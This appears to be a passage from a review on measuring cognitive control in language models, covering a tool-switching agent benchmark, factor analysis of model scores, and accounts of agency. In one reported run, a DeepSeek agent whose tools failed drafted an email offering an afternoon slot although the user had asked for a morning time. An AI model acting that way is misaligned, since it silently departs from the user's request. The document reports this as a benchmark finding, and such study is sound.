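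This is related to perseveration, but differs in that the model has no rule to give up and gets no feedback. It suggests a cause for perseveration in card sorting. Just after the rule changes, the record contains a long run of successes under the old rule and only one failure. If those successes make the model more likely to keep following the old rule, shortening the record should reduce perseveration.

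### An agent whose tools stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to office work. For example, a user asks the agent to find a 75-minute slot for two colleagues on Tuesday morning and draft an email. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free slot. All 15 tools take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions. One group works at a time, and the tools in the other two return only a failure message.

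Group A works for the first 15 turns, then group B replaces it without warning. After turn 40, Ye saves the session and continues it in three ways: A works again, group C works for the first time, or B keeps working as a control. Each branch splits again after turn 65, making nine versions of a 90-turn session. Ye ran this 16 times for each of four models in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The agents could see their full history throughout.

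The main measure is set-shifting accuracy. For each period after a possible change, Ye calculates the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group, then multiplies the shares together:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × …

If an agent calls one tool from the working group and one from another group on every turn, its share is 0.5 in each period and its accuracy over two periods is 0.25. But it can still complete every task, because one working call is enough. Ye therefore also reports completed tasks and how often the agent called no tools from the working group. The table shows what happened when C first replaced B. Claude Opus 4.8 was added to the main panel and had only six runs.

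| Model | Calls to working group | Turns that omitted it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% |

DeepSeek sent the largest share of its calls to the right group but left about a third of the tasks unfinished. GPT-5.5 spread its calls widely and completed most of its tasks. The better approach depends on the job, since extra calls take time and money but protect against a tool that fails.

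The control branch, in which B kept working, shows how much of this is due to switching. DeepSeek's accuracy was 0.82 when B kept working and 0.38 when C replaced it, so the change clearly hurt its performance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 when B kept working and 0.27 when A returned. Its low score after the change comes from a general habit of trying several groups, so it is little evidence about its ability to switch. MiMo sent 82% of its calls to A when A returned but only 40% to B when B kept working, so it probably did well with A because it had never really stopped using A, not because it switched back successfully.

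An agent can only perseverate with a group it has adopted, so Ye checked which runs had sent at least 80% of their calls to B just before C took over. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When the models left out C in these runs, they almost always went back to B, which is the classic perseverative error. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so it mainly had trouble forming a routine rather than leaving one.

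One DeepSeek run shows how rigidity can lead to errors in the task. The agent settled on A at the start and ignored both changes. The user had asked for a morning time. At turn 41 the agent tried two tools from A, noted "All failed", and drafted an email offering 1:30 p.m., a time it had taken from a time-zone tool.

### What changed with the harness

To find out whether these patterns came from Hermes, Ye ran three of the models in a second harness, pi, with four runs each. GPT-5.5 again kept the working group while trying others, and DeepSeek again left that group out. Ye concludes that the models keep their profiles, which is fair as a broad description, but the details changed a lot. DeepSeek had usually adopted B after the first change in Hermes, but in pi it sent only 20% of its calls to B and mostly stayed with A. With four runs, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason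 not to treat DeepSeek's score in one harness as a fixed property of the model.

Instructions, which are also part of a harness, had a larger effect. Ye added a short policy telling the agent to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, switch groups as soon as one failed, and avoid mixing groups.

| Model | Accuracy without the policy | Accuracy with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
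| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Some of GPT-5.5's gain must come from the advice against mixing, which addresses the habit that had lowered its score. But it also stopped leaving out the working group when C was new, so its switching improved too. Gemini and MiMo got the same instructions and barely changed. A more informative failure message, which called the tool temporarily unavailable, didn't help either model Ye tried it on, GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek.

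The descriptions of the tools also affected how many groups of tools the models used. In a separate test with cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 used all five groups on every turn when the descriptions presented the groups as parts of one service, and about one group when the descriptions presented them as rival providers. Gemini also narrowed its choice, but to a group that didn't work.

### Whether to score the model or the system

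Burnell and colleagues would score the whole system, including the harness. One objection is that this credits the model with work its tools have done. If someone adds up a restaurant bill correctly with a calculator, we learn little about her arithmetic.

How well the calculator comparison fits depends on what the harness does. In Ye's main test, Hermes kept the record and passed on the failure messages, but the model chose which tools to try, so Hermes was not acting as a calculator. Giving a model the written policy is more like explaining a method to someone who must still carry it out. Two of the four models mostly didn't follow the policy, perhaps because they couldn't.

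Haznitrama and colleagues added notes to some of their card-sorting games. After each turn, the notes recorded which attribute the model's choice had matched and whether the choice was correct. This made them more like a calculator, because the model no longer had to work out the match itself. On the harder picture version, the average improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). The human participants weren't allowed to take notes, so it would be unfair to compare them with the assisted models.

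A developer could also have a short program do the switching instead of the model. The program would send every request to the group that last worked and try the others in turn after a failure. If it makes one successful call on each of the 25 turns after a change, and at worst two failed calls before it finds the new group, its share is 25/27, or 0.93. Its accuracy over two changes is then about 0.86, as high as GPT-5.5's average with the written policy. In such a harness, Gemini would rarely fail a task for lack of a working tool. The program would give the system flexible control without improving Gemini's own.

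A system score shows whether a product will keep working when one of its tools breaks, which is what an office manager needs to know. But the score applies only to the version tested, and an update that removed the program could invalidate it. A model score measures what the model would contribute in a different harness. To get one, a tester has to run several models in the same harness and the same model in several harnesses, including one that provides only the tools and the record. Ye compared models within one harness and tried a second, but did not test a stripped-down harness like this, so the results can't show how much Hermes itself contributes.

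A claim that GPT-5.5 has flexible control is about the model itself, and the evidence is that it can follow a switching policy but often doesn't adopt one unprompted. A developer can address that with a paragraph of instructions. Gemini did little better when given the policy, so its developer would need to add a program like the one above or train the model further.

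## Whether the three capacities form clusters

A tester may want to combine a model's scores for self-monitoring, inhibition and flexible control, as the DeepMind framework does for the last two. This makes sense if models that are good at one are usually good at the others. Otherwise, the combined score doesn't measure any single ability, and a good Stroop result is no reason to expect an agent to switch tools when one breaks.

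### How factor analysis works

Psychologists use factor analysis to look for groups of related abilities, starting from the correlations between tests. Suppose four tests have these correlations across many models.

| | Stroop | Flanker | Card sorting | Tool switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flanker | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Card sorting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tool switching | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

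A factor is an unmeasured quantity that would explain why scores rise and fall together. A test's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. If two tests share one factor and nothing else, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

r = λ₁ × λ₂

No set of loadings on a single factor fits the table. Two loadings of 0.71 give a correlation of 0.5, which fits Stroop and flanker, but if all four tests had loadings of 0.71 on the same factor, Stroop and card sorting would also correlate at 0.5, and their actual correlation is 0.2. Two factors do fit, one for the conflict tests and one for the switching tests, if the factors correlate at 0.4. Stroop and card sorting then correlate at 0.71 × 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.2.

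A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, then the weighted total that captures the most of what is left. In this table, the total of all four scores captures 47.5% of the variance, and the difference between the conflict tests and the switching tests captures another 27.5%.

Both methods find only which tests go together, so a label such as "inhibition" still needs separate evidence.

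### How a general factor can hide or imitate groups

Now suppose the models also differ greatly in size, and larger ones do better on everything. If size adds four times each test's original variance, the correlations within each pair rise from 0.5 to 0.90, and those between the pairs rise from 0.2 to 0.84. The first component now captures almost 90% of the variance, and a researcher could easily conclude that the tests measure one ability. The two pairs still exist, though, and would reappear in a comparison of models of the same size.

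A general factor can also make tests look like a cluster. Suppose there is only one ability, and Stroop and flanker load on it at 0.9 while the other two tests load at 0.4. Stroop and flanker then correlate at 0.81, while each correlates with card sorting at only 0.36. They look like a cluster only because they measure the general ability better than the other tests do. To show that a cluster exists, a researcher therefore has to remove the general factor and check whether the tests still correlate.

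### Related but separable factors in people

The most influential evidence for clusters in people comes from Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), who gave 137 students nine tasks. Three tasks required shifting between rules, three required updating working memory, and three required inhibition. The inhibition tasks were the Stroop task, a stop-signal task in which participants withheld a response when they heard a tone, and a task in which they had to avoid looking at a flash.

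No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.34, but tasks meant to measure the same ability tended to correlate more strongly. Miyake and colleagues then compared several possible structures. Chi-squared, which measures how badly a structure fits the data, was 20.3 for three related factors, 36.2 for a single factor and 47.0 for three unrelated factors. The three related factors had correlations of 0.42 to 0.63 with one another, so the researchers concluded that the abilities are related but separable.

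The separation between inhibition and working memory was the least certain. Treating them as one factor raised chi-squared by 4.00, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for a significantly worse fit. The 95% interval for their correlation ran from 0.30 to 0.96, so they could be loosely related or almost the same ability.

The experiment also supports using card sorting as a test of flexible control in people. Students who were better at shifting made fewer perseverative errors, and their inhibition added little to the prediction of those errors. The experiment did not measure self-monitoring, so it can't show how self-monitoring relates to the other two capacities.

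Later research has not settled on the same three factors. Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) reviewed 46 samples, totaling 9,756 people, in a paper also called *The unity and diversity of executive functions*. They found support for different structures, ranging from a single factor to a general factor with smaller ones beneath it, but no separate factor for inhibition.

### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

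Part of this inconsistency may come from tests that don't rank people reliably. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain that this can be true even of tests with dependable effects, because experimenters prefer tests on which people differ little. Their measure of reliability is roughly:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

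Suppose two Stroop tests each slow people by 100 milliseconds on average. In both tests, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and people's true slowing doesn't change between sessions. True slowing has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds in the first test, which gives a reliability of 400 / 800, or 0.5. In the second, it has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, which gives 1,600 / 2,000, or 0.8. Almost everyone slows down in both tests, but the second ranks people much more reliably.

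Hedge and colleagues gave four tests of response control to two groups of students, then repeated them about three weeks later. The reliability of go/no-go false alarms was 0.76 in both groups. It was 0.60 and 0.66 for slowing in the Stroop task, 0.40 and 0.57 for slowing in the flanker task, and 0.36 and 0.49 for the usual stop-signal score.

Unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are:

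observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be only about 0.24, so a researcher could miss a real cluster.

Correcting for this changed some of Hedge and colleagues' results much more than others. The correlation between the go/no-go and stop-signal tasks, which both test withholding an action, rose from 0.52 to 0.90, so they may measure nearly the same thing. The correlation between slowing in the Stroop and flanker tasks rose only from 0.14 to 0.25. These corrections are rough estimates, but they suggest that tests of "inhibition" may not form a single cluster even in people.

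The low reliability is partly due to how the tests are designed. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with tests redesigned to encourage people to process the conflicting information. A flanker task and a combination of Stroop with a similar conflict task each gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

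### Inhibition in a wider set of tests

Whether researchers find an inhibition factor also depends on what else they test. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires, most related to self-regulation but some covering other abilities. CogBattery takes its human data on cognitive control from this project.

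The tasks produced five factors, none of which was inhibition. Stop-signal scores shared a factor with perception and movement time, and go/no-go d′ shared one with information-processing speed. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that if they had left out the measures of perception and movement time, they would probably have found a stop-signal factor and called it response inhibition.

Task scores also had little relationship with questionnaire scores, even when both were meant to measure the same trait. The questionnaires were more reliable, at 0.80 on average compared with 0.45 for the tasks, so noise in the task scores probably weakened the relationship. Combining tasks into factors produced reliable scores, but Eisenberg and colleagues still concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent trait.

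The human clusters are therefore a less settled standard than the labels on a test battery suggest. If tests of models don't show these clusters, models could differ from people, or researchers could be having the same difficulty they have had finding the clusters in people.

### The general factor in model benchmarks

Researchers first applied factor analysis to language models using general benchmarks rather than tests of control. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues argued that there were now enough models and benchmarks to study differences between models as psychologists study differences between people. They analysed 29 models on a large collection of language tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes their factors as including one for reasoning and one for language modelling,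 which covered tasks such as completing sentences.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a much stronger general factor. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A single factor did not fit the data well enough, so they added a smaller one covering knowledge, reading and writing.

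More recently, Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten popular benchmarks across 156 models and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reports a single factor across eight tests of Danish language and culture.

Models that do well on one general benchmark usually do well on others. But these benchmarks weren't designed to measure control, so we can't conclude from these results that control capacities belong to the same general ability. The strength of the general factor also depends on which models researchers include. If a sample runs from tiny models to the best available, almost any tests that larger models do better on will correlate highly.

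### CogBattery's test of the human groups

Hou and colleagues looked for groups among the 13 CogBattery tasks, using one score per task for each of the 54 models. The first principal component accounted for 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. When they removed the effect of size from every score, the first component still accounted for 27%, so model size does not explain everything the task scores have in common.

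They also found a second component, but it was only modestly stronger than expected from shuffled scores. N-back and flanker loaded on it in one direction, and betting and remembering a word list loaded in the other, which doesn't match any of the human groups. The component also changed considerably in some analyses when they resampled the model families.

To test the human task groups directly, Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time and predicted its score on each task. The baseline prediction used general ability, measured by the first component of the other 12 tasks. They then added the family's scores on the other tasks in the same group, after removing the part that general ability explained. For example, they checked whether a family's flanker and go/no-go scores helped predict its Stroop score better than general ability alone.

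Using the human task groups reduced the prediction error by only 3.0%, with an interval from a 5.9% increase to a 6.0% reduction. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. Of these, 14.6% reduced the error at least as much as the human groups, so the human groups were not clearly better than arbitrary ones. The small gain also depended on the two metacognition tasks and on one family of DeepSeek models.

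Grouping the tasks by response format, such as choosing a label or recalling a sequence, reduced the error by 4.6%. This was slightly more than the reduction from the human groups, but both reductions were within the range expected by chance.

### Whether the analysis could have found human-sized groups

A negative result like this is informative only if the analysis could have found groups if they existed. To check this, Hou and colleagues created 100 artificial sets of scores in which correlations were about 0.16 higher within groups than between them, the difference they had estimated from 345 people in Eisenberg's project.

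In 97 of the 100 simulated sets, at most 5% of random groupings did as well as the correct one. With the real models, 14.6% did, which is good evidence against groups as strong as those in the simulation. The interval for the reduction in error excluded zero in only 26 of the simulated sets, so an interval that includes zero is weak evidence against groups, even ones as strong as those in humans.

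The simulation also has limits, because Hou and colleagues added it after seeing the results, and the figure of 0.16 comes from five tasks in two groups, working memory and cognitive control. There may be no such difference among the other groups, even in people.

The analysis also does not show that the tasks cluster less in models than in people. On the same five tasks, the difference between within-group and between-group correlations was 0.16 in people and −0.02 in models. The 95% interval for the 0.18 gap runs from −0.10 to 0.37, which includes zero. The estimate is imprecise because five tasks provide only four pairs within groups and six between them, and the models come from only 23 families. In another human sample, with only three memory tasks, the result depended on how Hou and colleagues scored one of them.

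Unreliable scores can't explain the weak clustering here. Most CogBattery scores were highly consistent across halves or versions of a task, and the five used for this comparison had reliabilities of at least 0.97 in models. Yet digit span and n-back, which both test working memory, correlated at only 0.08 in models, compared with 0.32 in people.

The more serious problem is that the Stroop score in this analysis averages accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials, so it does not isolate interference. A model that gets 100% of congruent trials and 50% of incongruent ones right has the same score as a model that gets 75% of each, although only the first shows any interference. Hou and colleagues chose overall scores because differences between conditions tend to be unreliable. When they used those differences instead for most tasks, the human groups made predictions slightly worse, though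 again the effect was within the range of chance.

### Strong memory without strong control

De Langis and colleagues compared working memory with inhibition and flexible control more directly. They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 30 variations of the prompts. In some of the memory tasks, models had to remember items while judging equations or sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

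| Task | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse 15 digits | 0–83 | 0 |
| Remember items while judging equations | 92–99 | 53 |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98 | 48 |
| 2-back | 68–89 | 91 |
| Card sorting | 12–32 | 77 |

Apart from n-back, the models' weaknesses were card sorting and the flanker task. Written advice on how to sort the cards raised the highest card-sorting score only to about 50%.

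De Langis and colleagues infer that working memory in models does not support the other executive functions as it does in people. The gap between memory and control is large, but it doesn't show whether the abilities form a cluster. If three models scored 70, 80 and 90 on memory and 20, 30 and 40 on card sorting, all three would be strong on memory and weak on card sorting, yet the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated.

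They also report finding no human-like correlation between memory and the other tests, but give no figure. Their data could hardly have shown one for card sorting, because the scores varied so little. Five of the six models scored between 30% and 32% with the basic instructions, not far above the 25% that guessing would produce. And with six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

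Their comparison of models with and without written reasoning is more informative. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on conflicting flanker items from 47% to 91% but did not improve its card sorting, so inhibition and flexible control probably don't depend on exactly the same process. This pattern may be specific to the models tested. In card-sorting experiments by Hao and colleagues, reasoning took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost no completed rules to a perfect score.

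### Models from one family are not independent cases

Factor analysis treats each test-taker as a separate case, but models from the same family share much of their design and training. If a developer trains a family of ten models on both colour puzzles and card games, all ten will probably do well on Stroop and card sorting, and the two tests will seem to belong together. The ten results will reflect one developer's choice of training data, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence for a cluster.

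A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much independent evidence a sample contains:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number of models per family, and ρ is the correlation between scores within a family. For CogBattery, n is 54 and m is about 2.3. If ρ were 0.8, the 54 models would provide about as much information as 26 unrelated ones, and the six models that De Langis and colleagues tested would provide about as much as three.

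Hou and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole families and by predicting the scores of families held out of the analysis. But families can overlap. The reasoning version of Llama that De Langis and colleagues used had learned from DeepSeek-R1, so it has relatives in both. Larger samples don't necessarily solve the problem either, since a sample of 156 models is likely to contain many close relatives.

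### Three readings of the evidence

Models may have no clusters of control capacities. Larger models may just do better on most tasks, with the remaining differences specific to each task. CogBattery's comparison with random groupings supports this, because it would probably have detected clusters as strong as those in the simulation, though it doesn't rule out weaker ones.

Models may also have different clusters from people. Their abilities come from training on text, so tasks with a similar format might cluster even if psychologists assign them to different groups. In CogBattery, digit span and Stroop correlated at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. But this is one pair of tasks, and neither the second component nor the grouping by response format is reliable enough to establish a different set of clusters.

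The most convincing explanation for the lack of clear clusters, at least for the three control capacities, is that the tests are too crude. CogBattery has no test of switching rules, and most models gave uninformative results on its betting and flanker tests. De Langis and colleagues tested switching but not self-monitoring, and most of their models scored close to chance. No study here measures all three capacities well in the same large group of models.

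Testers therefore have no good reason yet to combine the three capacities into one score, or to infer one from another. Separate scores would remain useful whichever interpretation is right.

Researchers could also look for clusters within a single model by training it to resist one kind of conflict and measuring which of its other scores improve. If training on the Stroop task also improved its flanker and go/no-go scores but not its card-sorting score, that would be evidence of an inhibition cluster, and differences between model families could not explain the result.

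## Whether control capacities come in degrees or begin at a threshold

Separate scores suggest that a model can have a little inhibition or a lot. If self-regulation is part of what makes something an agent, agency may also come in degrees, though philosophers disagree about this. AI researchers' looser use of the word "agent" complicates the question. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about agency in philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe "agents" without assuming that they have subjective experience or robust moral responsibility.

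### Accounts that draw a line

The standard philosophical view, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to intention. Someone who flips a light switch because she wants to read is acting, while someone who trips and hits it with her elbow isn't. *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) quotes a strict version from Kenneth Himma, who holds that an agent must be able to have mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, that directly cause what it does. Himma thinks this presupposes consciousness. On his account, a system without such states has no agency at all, however well it does on a go/no-go test.

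Symons and Abumusab reject accounts on which agency requires rational deliberation, partly because familiar cases are hard to fit. They ask whether dolphins, bonobos and human infants would count as agents. A young child may grab a toy because she wants to play with it, without being able to reason about the consequences. On these accounts she is not an agent, although she clearly meant to take the toy.

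One reply is to lower the threshold, as *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) does with an account of agency that covers people and higher animals but requires neither life nor consciousness. On this account, an agent's actions always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, the ways it can interact with its surroundings, and the surroundings themselves. Its actions change all three in turn. An agent also develops new goals beyond those that evolution or a designer gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds.

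By this standard, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents, because people still prescribed what the models learned and how. But they think a case can be made that the characters in Smallville, a simulated town, are genuine agents within the simulation. ChatGPT controls each character, and software records the character's experiences. If these characters are agents, a harness that supplies a memory could take a system over the threshold without any change to the model.

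They keep a threshold mainly because we trust agents such as people with responsibilities, while we only rely on machines. If we mistook a system with a few agent-like qualities for an agent, we might remove safeguards that it still needs.

This is a good reason to be careful about safeguards, but it doesn't show that agency begins at a threshold. Trust comes in degrees. For example, a manager may let a new employee answer emails but not sign contracts. The conditions in their account also come in degrees, since animals differ in how much they learn and how many new goals they form. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that a blurred boundary can still separate different kinds of things, as dusk separates day from night.

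### Accounts that allow degrees and kinds

Symons and Abumusab think that agency varies in degree and kind, and that insisting on a threshold makes ethical questions about AI harder to answer. A self-driving car may have a high level of agency on a quiet motorway but less in a busy city centre. It may also have very little social agency. In Lisbon, pedestrians might expect a car to mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while in San Francisco the same manoeuvre might alarm them. After a crash, investigators need to know which decisions the car made and which the driver made. If they assume that the driver was the only agent, they may blame her for something the software did.

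A definition of agency can be too broad. An AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth counts thermostats, aeroplanes and countries as agents, along with worms and people. If nearly everything that does something is an agent, we learn very little by calling a language model an agent.

Symons and Abumusab adopt three minimal conditions for agency from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be distinct from its environment, be a source of activity in it, and regulate that activity according to some norm. A gliding bird is an agent because it adjusts its flight, but a drifting cloud is not. Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots meet the conditions in conversation, where they adapt their replies to what the other person writes while following built-in rules.

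But these conditions also set a threshold, though a low one. So the two sides disagree more about where the threshold is and how much differences above it matter than about whether it exists. Symons and Abumusab argue that agency comes in degrees, but they also accept a threshold for moral responsibility, since they hold that an agent either is or isn't responsible for an action.

### Degrees above a minimum

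In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) combines degrees with a threshold. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. Each comes in degrees, but Dung argues that nothing is an agent without at least minimal goal-directedness. On this view, a robot that moves at random isn't an agent, even if it acts without help and knocks things over, because it isn't pursuing a goal.

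The control capacities matter most at the higher levels. A system governed by habit repeats actions that have worked before. A more goal-directed system works out what each action would lead to and how much it values the result. Researchers test for this in animals by making a reward less attractive and checking whether the animal still works for it. Acting for reasons is more demanding still. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them, which would take considerable metacognition. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some simpler way.

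Dung's account also limits which comparisons make sense. System A has higher agency overall than System B only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A has levels of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1 on the five dimensions and B has 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, A is higher overall. If B's third level rises from 2 to 4, neither is higher overall, because A is higher on the first and fourth dimensions and B is higher on the third. Both profiles then add up to 13, so a single total would hide these differences.

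Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also use profiles, with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their scale for autonomy starts at "no autonomy", where a system can act only as its user dictates. They don't require a system to have human-like mental states, because a robot can find its way around a room without human-like beliefs about it.

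*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets a different minimum for agency, requiring a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Above this minimum, agency increases as each ability becomes more sophisticated. For instance, a language model adapts to the conversation so far, while a person can change strategy altogether.

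Critics of the mixed view can object that the choice of minimum looks arbitrary. Miehling and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it can't adapt if the heater starts to work differently. Dung's minimum is that a system aims for a state in many situations and maintains it despite disturbances, provided that attributing this goal helps us predict or explain the system's behaviour. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees when someone opens a window comes close to meeting this minimum.

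Dung can accept some borderline cases because he defends his account as useful. A biologist studying bacteria may need a lower minimum for agency than an engineer deciding which programs to supervise. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone who calls a model an agent has to say which minimum they are using.

### What a graded score leaves open

A test score can't settle whether control capacities come in degrees or begin at a threshold, because a measurement can have a different form from the thing it measures, or from the status that depends on it. A driving examiner may count a learner's mistakes, but the learner either gets a licence or doesn't. A height check at a fairground ride has only two results, although height is continuous.

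A graded score for inhibition doesn't show that inhibition itself is graded. A model that gets 80% of incongruent Stroop items right might have an 80% chance of overriding its habit on every item, or it might have an all-or-nothing mechanism that engages on 80% of the items. Testers who can read the probabilities a model assigns to its answers may be able to tell these cases apart. Partial inhibition should often give the correct answer a middling probability, while an all-or-nothing mechanism should give it a probability close to 1 on some items and close to 0 on others.

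Whether inhibition comes in degrees does not settle whether agency does. Himma could accept that inhibition comes in degrees and still hold that agency begins only with conscious intentions. Someone who thinks agency is graded could accept that inhibition is all or nothing and treat it as one of several components that determine how much agency a system has.

A claim that a model has "crossed a threshold" is ambiguous. It may refer to an abrupt change in the capacity itself, a cutoff someone chose on a continuous score, or a gradual improvement that the scoring rule made look like a jump.

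### Lines drawn for a decision

The profiles in Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery depend on cutoffs. Cacioli labels a model as having blanket confidence if it keeps at least 95% of its answers, and blanket withdrawal if it keeps at most 10%. To qualify for selective sensitivity, a model's withdrawal rate must be at least 15 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones (the withdraw delta). GLM-5 narrowly missed this cutoff, with a delta of 14.6 points.

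Cacioli doesn't claim that these cut-offs mark natural groups, and moving them by five points changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. He calls his values a "stability plateau" because they reproduce the labels he reports for all 20 models, but any cut-offs would reproduce the labels they were used to assign. On a real plateau, a small shift would change few labels.

He also reports a very large separation, 4.57 standard deviations, between the models with blanket confidence and those with selective sensitivity. He acknowledges that this is only descriptive, because the withdraw delta defines the groups. The comparison also leaves out the models in between. Grouping people by height and comparing only those taller than 180 centimetres with those shorter than 165 would also make them look like two distinct groups.

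Thresholds like these can still be useful if they reflect the decision someone has to make. Suppose it costs £2 to have a person check an answer, and an unchecked mistake costs £20. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a mistake costs £8 instead, the threshold rises to 25%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Researchers also set thresholds to decide which results to interpret. In CogBattery, Hou and colleagues checked whether their findings held among models that met a minimum standard on each task. On the 2-back task, models had to say "match" reliably more often to matching letters than to non-matching ones. Of the 54 models, 32 passed, but 19 of those had a balanced accuracy below 60% (guessing would give 50%), and only three reached 80%.

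A check of this kind removes some uninformative results, but it doesn't identify the point at which an ability begins. The passing score also depends on the length of the test. To do significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level, a model needs to get 59% right on a test of 100 two-option questions, but only 52.7% on a test of 1,000. A model that is slightly better than chance could therefore fail the short test and pass the long one.

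### Jumps made by the scoring rule

A scoring rule can create a threshold where neither the model nor the decision has one. Suppose a model names the colours in a list, and the list counts as correct only if every answer is right. If each answer has the same chance p of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect list of n words is:

P(perfect list) = pⁿ

| Accuracy on each word | 5 words | 10 words | 20 words | 40 words |
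|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

On lists of 40 words, increasing accuracy on each word by nine percentage points raises the score from about 1% to 67%. Anyone who saw only the list scores might think the model had acquired a new ability.

The share of perfect lists also depends on how the mistakes are spread across lists. A model that gets every word wrong in one list out of ten, and every word right in the others, also has 90% accuracy on each word, but 90% of its lists are perfect.

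Card sorting has a similar rule. In the version that Hao and colleagues used, a player completes a rule only after ten correct matches in a row. If the chance of a correct match is p on every card, the average number of cards needed for such a run is:

(1 − p¹⁰) / ((1 − p) × p¹⁰)

To complete a rule, a player would need on average about 411 cards at 60% accuracy, 42 at 80% and 13 at 95%. Since the whole game has 64 cards, a player with 60% accuracy would usually complete no rules, while one with 95% would complete several. The calculation is rough because real players do worse just after a rule changes. Still, it suggests that models completing almost no rules when answering directly may have been better at sorting than that score implies.

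Even the accuracy on a single item can hide a gradual change. In CogBattery, models ran at temperature zero, so they gave whichever answer was most probable. Suppose a model gives the written word a probability of 0.51 and the ink colour 0.49 on every Stroop item. It gets every item wrong. If a slightly better model reverses those probabilities, accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, although each probability has changed by only 0.02.

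### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated this question about language models' abilities in general. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these apparent jumps came from how researchers had scored the models. In arithmetic, for example, a model got no credit unless every digit was right. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same kind of output by how close it came to the right answer, performance improved much more smoothly with size.

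Wei replied that partial credit is sometimes irrelevant, because someone who asks for the sum of two numbers may have no use for an answer that is nearly right. This is a good defence of strict scoring, but it doesn't show that the ability itself develops suddenly, since a gradual rise in accuracy can produce a sudden rise in usefulness.

Strict scoring may not explain every case in which an ability seems to appear suddenly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. They found this pattern even with continuous scores. But an ability that starts to improve at a certain point can still grow gradually from there, so their result is better evidence of a starting point than of a sudden jump to full ability.

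Researchers testing self-control should compare several scores before inferring a jump in the capacity. If a model's list score jumps while its accuracy on each word and the probability it assigns to the correct answer rise slowly, the scoring rule probably caused the jump. If all three change abruptly at the same point, the capacity itself may have changed.

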